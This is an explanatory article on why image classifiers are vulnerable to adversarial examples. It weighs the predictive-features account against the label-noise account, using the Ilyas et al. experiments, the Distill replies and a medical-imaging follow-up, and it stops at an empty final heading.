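# Adversarial examples as predictive features or as label noise, and what each account implies for robust training

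## What is an adversarial example, and what do the two accounts claim?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, two photographs look identical to a person, but the classifier names the animal correctly in one and wrongly in the other. Szegedy and colleagues first observed the effect in neural networks in 2013, according to *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), and researchers have disagreed about its cause ever since. Two of the explanations concern how a picture relates to its label. According to one, the small change exploits patterns that do predict the class but are easily disrupted. On the other account, the change alters which label the picture should have, so keeping the old label in training makes that label partly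 wrong.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers and returns a probability for each class. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes such as dog, cat, frog and plane, each image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. The probabilities the classifier returns for an image depend on its weights, θ, the adjustable numbers inside the network.

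The loss measures how badly the classifier's output fits the image's assigned label, which is the label it has in the dataset. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to that label. For an image labelled "dog", the loss is about 0.1 if the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives a probability of 0.1. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss changes as each weight or pixel value varies. In training, software repeatedly computes the gradient with respect to the weights and moves them a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

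### The perturbation budget

The perturbation budget, ε, limits the size of the change, and its meaning depends on how size is measured. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the ordinary length of the perturbation. Digital images usually store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these numbers to between 0 and 1. An L∞ budget of 8/255, a common setting for CIFAR-10, therefore lets every value move up or down by at most 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and the image's other 3,071 values can each change by up to 8 steps as well.

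The two norms allow different changes to an image. An attacker who changes every value by the full L∞ budget of 8/255 adds faint noise across the whole image, with an L2 length of about 1.74. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) also uses an L2 budget of 2.5, which would let the attacker instead change six values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) shows how changing every input by 3% of its range can have a large effect, using the simplest case, a classifier that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker moves every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the total shifts by ε times the number of inputs times the average size of a weight. With 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255, that is about 96 average weights, whereas moving one typical input across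 its full range shifts the total by one. Deep networks are not linear, but the paper argues that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. This explains the size of the effect but not what patterns the weights have picked up from the data, which is where the feature account starts.

Setting a budget also assumes that no change within it alters what the picture shows. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* justifies this assumption by noting that 8-bit images discard any change smaller than one step, so a classifier should not respond to such a change, at least where the classes are well separated. A budget of 8/255 is eight times larger than one step and needs a different justification. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) appealed to perceptual similarity and left fuller notions of similarity to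 later work. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) goes further, inferring that such perturbations carry no semantic meaning because people mostly cannot see them, an inference the label-noise account rejects.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker starts from the original image x, or from a random point within the budget around it, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value. The L∞ version uses only the sign of each entry: a value goes up by a fixed step α if raising it raises the loss, and down by α if lowering it does. Some values may now lie outside the budget. The attacker pulls each of these back to the nearest permitted number, which is the projection, then computes a fresh gradient at the new point and repeats. In symbols, with y for the label and Π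 for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

Nakkiran's L∞ settings are typical, with a budget of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and ten steps. Ten steps in one direction would move a value 20/255 from where it began, so the projection is needed to keep it within the budget. In the L2 version, the attacker rescales each gradient step to a fixed length and shrinks the total perturbation whenever it grows longer than ε. The older fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step of size ε. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a particular wrong class and takes steps that lower the loss for that class, instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

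PGD is a search, so it can miss the worst points. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much worse points than PGD does, but allowed that isolated worse points might exist.

### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small on the images as they are. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst version of each image within the budget. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as one problem inside another:

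$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

Here D is the distribution that images and labels come from, and δ is the perturbation. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the δ that gives the highest loss for a given image and the current weights. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to lower that loss. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch against the current weights, then takes a training step on the perturbed images. It runs PGD again for the next batch because a perturbation that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones.

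An adversarial perturbation changes the image from x to x + δ but leaves the label y unchanged, so every adversarial example has an inherited label, that of its clean original. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* already described this as using a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points" instead of asking a person, though few people worried about the heuristic at the time.

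Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under attack. Strictly, an image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under every perturbation within the budget. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) defines the corresponding error this way. Since the budget includes leaving the image unchanged, robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy. Testers can run only the attacks they have, so a reported figure is an upper bound that a stronger attack may lower. The perturbed image is scored against the original's label, so the definition assumes, as the training does, that the perturbation doesn't change the correct label.

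### What each account makes of a dog

A classifier correctly labels a photograph of a dog. An attacker then alters the photograph using projected gradient descent (PGD), with "cat" as the target class and a perturbation budget of 8/255. A person still sees the same dog, but the classifier now returns "cat" with high confidence.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed the feature account in *Adversarial Examples are not Bugs, they are Features* (2019). They argue that images contain many useful features, meaning patterns that correlate with the label, and that some are non-robust, meaning that a perturbation within the budget can reverse the correlation. A classifier trained only for accuracy relies on both robust and non-robust features because both improve accuracy, and an attack succeeds by flipping the non-robust ones. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026)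 adds that non-robust features generally look like noise to people when isolated.

On this account, the robust features in the perturbed photograph, such as the muzzle and ears, still indicate a dog, while some of the non-robust features now indicate a cat. The classifier is wrong by human standards, but it responded to a pattern that does correlate with cats in the data. Training on the perturbed image with the label "dog" therefore makes sense, because it penalises the model for relying on that non-robust pattern.

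Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that every adversarial example works this way. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted that overfitting and other model faults can also produce them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples that do not directly draw on non-robust features "adversarial bugs".

The label-noise account starts from the true label distribution, P(Y|x), which is the probability of each class given the image. In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue that a perturbation that pushes an image towards another class changes these probabilities, while the perturbed image keeps the original image's label. Adversarial training therefore contains label noise, meaning training examples whose assigned label differs from the true one, even if the annotators made no mistakes.

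Suppose the original photograph is a dog with probability 1 and the perturbed one is a dog with probability 0.9. Then among many images like the perturbed one, the label "dog" is wrong about one time in ten, and a model that fits every label exactly also fits the errors. The label is a useful correction under the feature account, but too certain under the label-noise account.

Ilyas and colleagues explain why an ordinarily trained classifier mislabels the perturbed picture of a dog, while Dong and colleagues explain what can go wrong when someone then trains on that picture. Dong and colleagues cite the earlier paper for their premise that a perturbation can distort what an image means. The accounts conflict over what determines P(Y|x) for the perturbed picture. If human judgement is the standard and people still see a dog, the perturbation hasn't changed the probabilities, and "dog" is correct.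 If the standard is everything in the image that predicts the class, including fragile patterns, some of the probability has shifted to "cat".

### Three claims that share the name "label noise"

Writers on adversarial examples attach the phrase to three separate claims, and evidence for one often turns up in arguments about another.

The noisy-data claim is that mislabelled training examples can make a network vulnerable to attack. Suppose an annotator labelled another dog photograph "cat". A network trained until it fits every label will classify that photograph as a cat, and may well do the same for images very close to it. A small change to a correctly labelled dog near this region can then be enough to move it inside. Sanyal and colleagues argued for this in 2020, though they said label noise is not the only cause of vulnerability. Paleka and Sanyal proved a more general version in *A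 law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022).

Dong and colleagues make the shifted-label claim. They argue that even if every original label is right, perturbing the images introduces label noise, because the trainer alters an image of a dog but keeps the label "dog".

The copying claim concerns a different training set, in which the altered dog image is labelled "cat". Ilyas and colleagues built datasets of such images, whose labels look wrong to people, as part of the evidence for their account. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, replied that training on these images is a form of distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. The "cat" label is the attacked classifier's output for the altered image, and a new model can learn from it whether or not the perturbation matters. The copying claim is about what this experiment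 shows, and it doesn't explain why the original classifier failed or diagnose adversarial training.

None of the three claims implies another. If small perturbations never altered the true class, the shifted-label claim would be false, but a network that had memorised an annotator's mistakes could still be vulnerable because of them. If a dataset contained no labelling mistakes, the noisy-data claim would not apply to it, but the shifted-label claim would be unaffected. Dong and colleagues assume error-free original labels in their proof. The copying claim could be true or false in either case, since it depends on whether a classifier's wrong answers carry enough information to train a second one.

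The remedies also differ. Correcting every wrong label in CIFAR-10 by hand would remove the vulnerability that the noisy-data claim describes. But adversarial training would still give the perturbed dog image the original image's label, "dog", whether or not that label was right, and Wallace's objection to the mislabelled datasets would still apply.

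## What evidence is there that perturbations carry predictive features?

The feature account makes a testable prediction. If an attack on a photograph of a dog adds patterns that really indicate cats, a new classifier should be able to learn something about cats from such photographs, even though they look like dogs. Ilyas and colleagues ran this experiment in 2019, along with a companion experiment in which they tried to remove the fragile patterns from a dataset. Both experiments rely on a formal definition of a feature.

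### Measuring usefulness and robustness

The definitions cover two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that takes an image and returns a number, such as a score for how furry the animal looks. Ilyas and colleagues shift and rescale every feature so that its average over the data is 0 and its average square is 1, which makes features on different scales comparable. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if

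$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right]\ \ge\ \rho.$$

The product y·f(x) is positive when the feature's sign matches the label, so a larger ρ means that the feature tracks the class more closely. A useful feature is also γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if the average stays at or above γ when an attacker perturbs every image in the way that hurts this feature most:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right]\ \ge\ \gamma.$$

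Δ(x) is the set of perturbations that the budget allows, and "inf" is the lowest value the attacker can reach. A useful, non-robust feature has a ρ clearly above 0 but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. The attacker can push the feature's average correlation with the true label below zero, so that on average it points to the wrong class.

Engstrom and colleagues give the simple case of a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a perturbation budget of 0.1. Suppose the feature is a single input value, cats are labeled +1 and dogs −1, and half the images show cats. The product y·f(x) is 1 for every image, so ρ = 1. An attacker can lower a cat's value to 0.9 or raise a dog's to −0.9, which reduces the product to 0.9 for every image. Therefore γ = 0.9, and the feature is robust.

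A second, fainter input value is 0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs. Multiplying it by 20 gives it an average square of 1, so the feature is again 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and ρ is again 1. But the same attacker can lower a cat's value from 0.05 to −0.05, which changes the feature from 1 to −1, and can do the reverse for dogs. The product then falls to −1 for every image, so the faint value is non-robust even though it is exactly as useful as the strong one.

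In this framework a classifier is a weighted sum of features, and the sign of the sum gives the predicted class. Ordinary training puts weight on whatever correlates with the label. Both values have ρ = 1, so the loss does not favour the strong one. A classifier that weights them equally gives an unperturbed cat a score of 1 + 1 = 2. After an attack on both values the score is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and the classifier predicts "dog". Its standard accuracy is 100% and its robust accuracy is 0%, whereas a classifier that used only the strong value would score 100% on both.

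### A training set without the fragile patterns

Nobody can list the features in a real photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a trained network to identify them. The last layer of a deep classifier computes weighted sums of the penultimate activations, which are the outputs of the layer before it. These activations therefore serve as the features in the definition. In an adversarially trained network, they should mostly be robust features.

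The network was a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image classifier. They trained it adversarially on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5. To build what they call the robustified set, they took each training image x and picked another training image at random as a starting point. They then altered the pixels of the starting image, over 1,000 gradient steps, to bring its penultimate activations as close as possible to those of x. If g(x) stands for the activations, the problem is

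$$\min_{x_r}\ \lVert g(x_r)-g(x)\rVert_2 .$$

The resulting image, x_r, went into the new training set with the label of x. The search started from a randomly chosen image so that any patterns the robust network ignores would be unrelated to that label. Assuming the search doesn't change those patterns, only the features the robust network uses still predict the label.

Next they trained a new classifier on the robustified set in the ordinary way, without any attacks, and tested it on the unmodified CIFAR-10 test images. As a control, they used the same procedure to build another set from an ordinarily trained network.

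| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robustified set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

At the smaller budget, robust accuracy rose from about 4% to about 48% with the same training method, so the data must explain the difference. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 PGD steps, lowered this accuracy by no more than 2%. Other network architectures gave the same results, which makes it unlikely that the images simply encoded the weights of one ResNet-50.

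The robustness is only partial. At a perturbation budget of 0.5, the new classifier had a robust accuracy of 21.85%, compared with 70.90% for the robust network used to create the dataset. Some of the shortfall comes from overfitting, and some from the difference between robustified and ordinary images. At a budget of 0.25, the classifier's robust accuracy was 77% on the robustified images it had trained on, 62% on robustified test images and 48% on the original test images. The procedure also requires an existing robust network, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that it is a form of distillation.

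Images in the control set mostly look like the randomly chosen pictures they started from, so a picture of a ship may carry the label "frog". A classifier trained only on this set still got 87.68% of ordinary test images right. Engstrom and colleagues cite the set as their clearest case of a model learning well from data in which people find nothing meaningful.

### Dogs perturbed towards "cat" and labelled "cat"

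The search that produced the control set had no perturbation budget, so it says little about the small changes that an attacker makes. For the next experiment, Ilyas and colleagues kept every change within a budget. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50, drew a random target class t for each training image, and used targeted PGD to find

$$x_{adv}=\underset{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\ L_C(x',t),$$

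where L_C is the loss of the ordinary network. The attack took 100 steps, with an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, moves each of them by only about 2 of its 255 steps. They also used Restricted ImageNet, which groups classes from the large ImageNet photograph collection into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and insect, with a budget of 3.

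Each perturbed image was then labelled with its target class, so a dog perturbed towards "cat" entered the training set as a cat. About one CIFAR-10 label in ten is correct by chance, because the random draw of target classes includes the image's own class. Across the training set, what a person sees in an image does not help predict its label.

They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on ordinary images with their correct labels. It got 63.3% right on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would get 10%, and 87.9% on Restricted ImageNet.

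Engstrom and colleagues explain why this result counts against the view that attacks only exploit faults in a classifier. Suppose the original network had put a large weight on a pattern unrelated to cats in ordinary photographs. An attacker could use the pattern to make the network classify dogs as cats, and a new classifier trained on the perturbed images would learn to associate the pattern with the label "cat". But the new classifier would do no better than guessing on ordinary photographs.

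### Why the permuted labels make a stronger test

Even when the labels are random, a classifier trained on the perturbed images could succeed by using a robust feature. The strong input value from the earlier example shows how. That value is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and before the attack it has no correlation with the random labels. The attack then raises it by 0.1 when the target is "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 when the target is "dog", so it averages 0.1 among images labeled "cat" and −0.1 among those labeled "dog". From this difference, a classifier could learn that high values mean "cat" and get every unperturbed test image right.

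To measure the leakage of robust features, Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, took ten features from a robust linear classifier, whose robustness can be verified by calculation, and trained a linear model on those features alone, using the random-label version of CIFAR-10. The model reached 23.5% accuracy on the ordinary test set. Goh calls this a weak lower bound because more might leak through nonlinear features. Goh compares it with a total of 88%, but that figure matches the result for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so leakage may explain a larger share of the accuracy than the comparison suggests.

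The permuted set closes the loophole by setting the target to t = (y + 1) mod C, where y is the original class and C is the number of classes. The attack and the budget stay the same. In CIFAR-10's numbering, dogs are labeled "frog", frogs are labeled "horse", and trucks, the last class, are labeled "airplane".

With two classes, every cat image would be labeled "dog" and every dog image "cat". A cat's strong value falls only from 1 to 0.9, so images labeled "dog" now have a strong value of 0.9, and the strong value's correlation with the labels is −0.9. A classifier that learned from it would get every ordinary test image wrong. The same cat's faint value moves from 0.05 to −0.05, which is the value real dogs have, so what a classifier learns from the faint value does carry over to ordinary images.

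A classifier could fit the permuted CIFAR-10 set very well by recognising the visible animal and answering "frog" for every dog, but it would then score close to 0% on the ordinary test set. The classifier that Ilyas and colleagues trained on the permuted set scored 43.7% on that test.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
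| Random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Permuted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 column is easier to interpret because its ten classes are equal in size, whereas 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes behind Restricted ImageNet belong to "dog". When Goh repeated the leakage test with the permuted labels, the robust linear features gave 6.81%, below the 10% expected from guessing. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the 43.7%.

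Ilyas and colleagues also scored their CIFAR-10 classifier against the shifted labels, counting "frog" as the right answer for a dog. It got 16.2%, so it sometimes relied on the visible animal but far more often on the hidden pattern. The result reversed when they rebuilt the permuted set by attacking an adversarially trained network instead of an ordinary one, with the new classifier scoring 5.8% against the correct labels and 65.5% against the shifted ones. Small perturbations hardly change a robust network's predictions, so these images contained no strong non-robust pattern for the target class, and the classifier learned from the visible animal instead. The same substitution in the random-label set cut accuracy from 63.3% to 25.2%, which is still above chance and consistent with the leak Goh found.

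The experimenters chose their training settings by searching over several options, which could have tuned those settings to the test set. To check for this, they ran the classifiers on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers had collected separately. Accuracy was 44% after training on the permuted labels and 55% after training on the random ones.

The permuted set also helps with a weakness in the definitions. Ilyas and colleagues concede that a feature can count as useful and non-robust under their definitions even when all of its predictive power is robust. An example is the sum of a useful, robust feature and a useless, fragile one. An attack on this sum would flip only the useless part. The robust part would still indicate the original class, so a classifier trained on the permuted labels would learn to associate it with the wrong label and fail on the test set. The classifiers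 did not fail, which supports the stronger claim that the non-robust features are predictive in themselves, a claim the definitions cannot express.

The permuted labels are still the attacked network's own outputs, however, so Wallace's distillation objection applies to them too.

### Transfer between architectures

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, even one with a different architecture and different training images. On the feature account, this happens because both networks have learned similar fragile patterns. If so, ResNet-50's adversarial examples should most often fool the architectures that learn most from a permuted set built with ResNet-50.

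Ilyas and colleagues compared five architectures: VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and ResNet-50. They trained each one on the permuted set and measured its accuracy on the ordinary test set, which was between 25% and 50%. They also trained each one normally and measured how often adversarial examples made for ResNet-50 fooled it, which was between 60% and 100%. The architectures that were more accurate after training on the permuted set were also easier to fool. This held even when an attack counted as successful only if the other network predicted the class the attacker had chosen.

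Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer. A new classifier trained on them could not learn to classify ordinary images, and Engstrom and colleagues report that this result falls on the same trend line as the five architectures. But the sample is small, and one of the five architectures was also used to produce the attacks. The correlation also doesn't show whether networks share patterns because the patterns are in the data or because similar architectures make similar mistakes.

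### What Ilyas and colleagues claim, and what they do not

Ilyas and colleagues argue that classifiers are vulnerable because they respond to patterns that help them classify new images. They accept that vulnerability has other causes too, and in a footnote they cite Nakkiran's non-transferable examples as a case. But they argue that these useful but non-robust features will keep classifiers vulnerable, even if overfitting is eliminated, until training discourages models from using them.

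Engstrom and colleagues add that the dataset only partly explains why classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples. A dataset may contain a useful non-robust feature that a particular network never learns, and perhaps only certain architectures can learn the features that make classifiers vulnerable. But they reject the idea that some standard part of training, such as the optimiser or the type of network, makes classifiers vulnerable whatever the data. Their counterexample is the robustified set, because classifiers trained on it in the standard way became considerably more robust.

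Tanay and Griffin proposed that adversarial examples come from overfitting, so better regularisation might remove them. The mislabelled sets count against this as a complete explanation, because patterns that came only from overfitting would not help on new images. Other researchers argued that in spaces with very many dimensions, almost every image must lie close to a decision boundary. Ilyas and colleagues reply that adversarial training does produce reasonably robust classifiers, so high dimensionality cannot be the full explanation. They do not dispute the finding of Schmidt and colleagues that robust learning needs more data. If robust training discards the non-robust features, a classifier can learn less from each image and so needs more of them.

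### A test on medical images

In 2026, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* extended the random-label experiment from the everyday photographs of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to five datasets from the MedMNIST collection: PathMNIST (tissue slides), PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays), OctMNIST (retinal scans), OrganSMNIST (CT slices) and BreastMNIST (ultrasound).

The researchers trained a convolutional network, WRN-16-8, on each dataset at 32 by 32 pixels. They took the training images that it classified correctly and perturbed each one toward a randomly chosen target class, using 100 steps of PGD with an L∞ budget of 4/255. Then they relabeled each perturbed image with its target class and trained a new network of the same type on these images. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, because some diagnoses are much more common than others.

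The new networks scored 59.24% on PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. They also scored well above chance on the other three datasets. Doubling the perturbation budget to 8/255 raised some scores and lowered others, but all five stayed well above chance.

The researchers compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones to see how much non-robust features add when robust ones are also available. On unmodified images, the ordinary network scored higher, with 88.55% against 76.08% on PathMNIST and 82.90% against 72.60% on OctMNIST. On images degraded by noise, blur, altered contrast and similar defects, the adversarially trained network scored higher, with 45.78% against 24.89% on PathMNIST and 60.90% against 27.72% on OctMNIST. Adversarial training gave the best result on degraded images for every dataset except PneumoniaMNIST.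 Under AutoAttack, a standard group of strong attacks, the adversarially trained networks kept between 57% and 74% accuracy, while the ordinary networks and those trained on the mislabelled images fell to almost zero.

The experiment extends the 2019 finding to several kinds of medical image, though only with small images and one type of network. It used only random targets, with no permuted set, so some of the 59% and 82% could come from the leakage that Goh found in CIFAR-10. The gap between ordinary and adversarially trained networks does not depend on mislabelled images, but it has more than one possible explanation. Adversarial training may reduce accuracy because it removes useful features, or because, as the label-noise account holds, it trains the network on labels that are partly wrong.

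## Do the mislabelled-image experiments show features, or one model copying another?

Ilyas and colleagues used a trained network to guide each perturbation in their mislabelled sets, and each image's label matches that network's output. A new classifier trained on these images might therefore only be recovering what the old one had learned. In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several comments on their paper, each with a reply. The comments by Wallace, Goh and Nakkiran are the most relevant to this problem.

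### Learning from a network's ordinary mistakes

Wallace tested whether the perturbations were needed. He trained a ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, for only two passes over the CIFAR-10 training set, which gave it a test accuracy of 63.1%. He then relabelled all 50,000 training images with the network's predictions and threw away the ones it had classified correctly. This left 18,768 unmodified images, all with wrong labels. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these images classified 49.7% of the ordinary test images correctly.

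In his next experiment, Wallace trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, until it reached 99.1% accuracy. He then used it to label Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures in the same format, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures with these labels scored 91.04% on real digits. Adjusting the brightness and contrast of the clothing pictures to match MNIST raised the score to 94.5%.

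Wallace also gave a toy example with 32 random points in a square, each with a random label. A small network learned all 32 labels. Wallace perturbed the points until the network changed its predictions, labelled the perturbed points with those wrong predictions, and trained a second network on them. The second network classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly, and its decision boundary loosely followed the first network's.

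Wallace concludes that all these cases, including the mislabelled adversarial sets, are distillation, and that it works without any adversarial perturbation.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that the answer depends on what the new network copies. It can't be copying the old network's weights, because the experiments also work when the two networks have different architectures. It could be copying the old network's features, but they say that is their own hypothesis. For example, a moderately accurate network might associate green backgrounds with frogs, and so label a horse in a field "frog". A new network trained on that picture and label learns the same association, which helps it recognize real frogs. If the old network had relied on features that fail on new images, the new network would fail on them too.

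The reply is right that copying can't create predictive power that the original network lacked. Wallace's toy example doesn't contradict this, because its labels were random and he tested the second network on the same 32 points that the first had memorised. On fresh points with random labels, both networks would be right about half the time. The CIFAR-10 test images, by contrast, were new to both networks.

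Wallace's photographs also differ from the permuted set because their labels contain information about the old network, whose mistakes determined which horses were labelled "frog". In the permuted set, every dog is labelled "frog" whichever network the experimenters attack, so the new classifier can learn about that network only from the changed pixels. Without the perturbations, the classifier would learn only to call dogs frogs. Wallace's experiment therefore shows that wrong labels can pass on useful features without any perturbation, but not that the perturbations in the permuted set are unnecessary.

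### How much of the signal is robust?

Goh also questioned whether the patterns in the perturbations are fragile. In his leakage test, robust features alone gave 23.5% accuracy with random labels and 6.81% with permuted labels, compared with 10% for guessing. With random labels, the robust features' improvement over guessing was about a quarter of the full classifier's on CIFAR-10.

Engstrom and colleagues call the concern valid and say it was one of their main reasons for building the permuted set. They still think the random-label set shows that a model can learn from images whose labels look meaningless to people, but they base their claim about non-robust features on the permuted set.

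Goh required his features to withstand an L2 perturbation of 0.25, while the attack that produced the images had a budget of 0.5, so some of them might be fragile at the larger budget. This probably matters little, because features that the attack had reversed would have pushed the accuracy above 10%, and it was 6.81%. But his result doesn't help decide between features and copying, because a network can copy robust features as well as fragile ones.

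### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran tried to build adversarial examples without any features of the target class, because ordinary PGD might add such features as a side effect. Planes usually appear against blue sky, so an attack that pushes an image of a dog towards the label "plane" may make the image slightly bluer, and another network trained on it could learn to associate blue with planes.

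To prevent this he trained ten more ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, each from a different random start. If f is the network under attack, f₁ to f₁₀ are the others, y is the original class and t is the target class, each step of his attack is

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{k}-\alpha\big(\nabla_x L(f,x^{k},t)+\mathbb{E}_i[\nabla_x L(f_i,x^{k},y)]\big)\Big).$$

The attack searches for an image that f, the attacked network, classifies as a plane and the other ten networks still classify as a dog. The term with f moves the image towards the target class for f, while the average over the other ten moves it towards the original class for them.

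Nakkiran measured how often these images made a freshly trained ResNet-18 that was not used in the attack predict the target class. He then repeated the permuted-label experiment with these images, training a new classifier and scoring it on ordinary test images against both the correct labels and labels shifted by one class.

| Attack | Success on attacked network | Transfer to new network | Accuracy after training, correct labels | Accuracy after training, shifted labels |
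|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's examples fooled the attacked network almost as often as PGD's did, but hardly ever fooled another one. A classifier trained on them learned to call a dog a frog, as a person would expect from the labels, and got only 2.5% of the ordinary test images right. So not every adversarial example contains features that help on new images. Nakkiran calls the ones that don't "bugs", and argues that whether an attacker finds bugs or features depends on the method of attack.

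Engstrom and colleagues accept that such bugs exist, but dispute the suggestion that PGD adds features only as a minor side effect. If it did, a classifier trained on the permuted set should rely mainly on the visible animal, and so score higher on the shifted labels than on the correct ones. Theirs scored far higher on the correct labels. Nakkiran's own PGD results give this argument mixed support. In his L2 version, the classifier also scored higher on the correct labels, but only by 33.2% to 27.3%, and he used a budget of 2.5, five times theirs. In his L∞ version, it scored 40.4% on the shifted labels and 23.7% on the correct ones.

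### Why this also counts against pure distillation

Engstrom and colleagues use Nakkiran's result to answer Wallace. In the simplest version of the distillation account, a new network can reconstruct an old one from the old network's outputs on any large enough set of inputs, whatever they contain. This is roughly true for a linear classifier, because the number of labelled points needed to determine its boundary can be just one more than the number of input values. A deep network can fit far more patterns of labels, so even a large set of its outputs may leave most of its behaviour undetermined. Engstrom and colleagues cite Milli and colleagues, who could not reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise.

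Nakkiran's training set tests the same idea with photographs. The attacked network gives the assigned label to 98.6% of his images, almost the same share as for PGD's. Yet a new classifier learned to recognise ordinary images from the PGD set but not from Nakkiran's. The number of labels that match the network's outputs can't explain this difference, so it must come from the content of the perturbations.

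Nakkiran's attack leaves out features of the target class, but it may also strengthen features of the original class, because it moves the image towards that class for the other ten networks. A perturbed dog image labelled "frog" could then contain more dog patterns than before, which would make the wrong association easier to learn. His experiment doesn't separate this effect from the absence of target-class features.

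*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* confirms that non-transferable examples fail to teach a new model, and reports another difference between them and PGD examples. The researchers made both kinds with an L∞ budget of 16/255, then applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes they had used in training. The attacked network still predicted the target class for 95.1% of the altered PGD examples, compared with 3.9% of the non-transferable ones. It returned to the correct class for 85.7% of the non-transferable examples.

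These bugs are therefore tied to an exact arrangement of pixels as well as to one network. This makes the comparison with PGD less clean, because a new classifier trained with the same random changes would mostly see versions of the images that the old network no longer assigns to the target class. The researchers also expect bugs and features to form a spectrum, with even the non-transferable examples containing some features. They found bugs more often at small perturbation budgets, while at larger ones PGD mostly changed predictive features.

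Nakkiran also points out that renaming the permuted set's labels renames the classifier's predictions in the same way. Training on dogs perturbed towards "frog" and labelled "frog" produces a classifier that recognises many real frogs. If the same images keep the label "dog", the classifier will call those real frogs dogs. Every training label then looks correct to a human, and none of the targeted images is labelled with the attacked network's output, but the classifier still learns information from that network. Nakkiran infers from the original 43.7% that an attacker who could make invisible changes to every training image could make a classifier give the shifted label that often, calling cats birds and dogs deer.

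### What theory says about learning from perturbations

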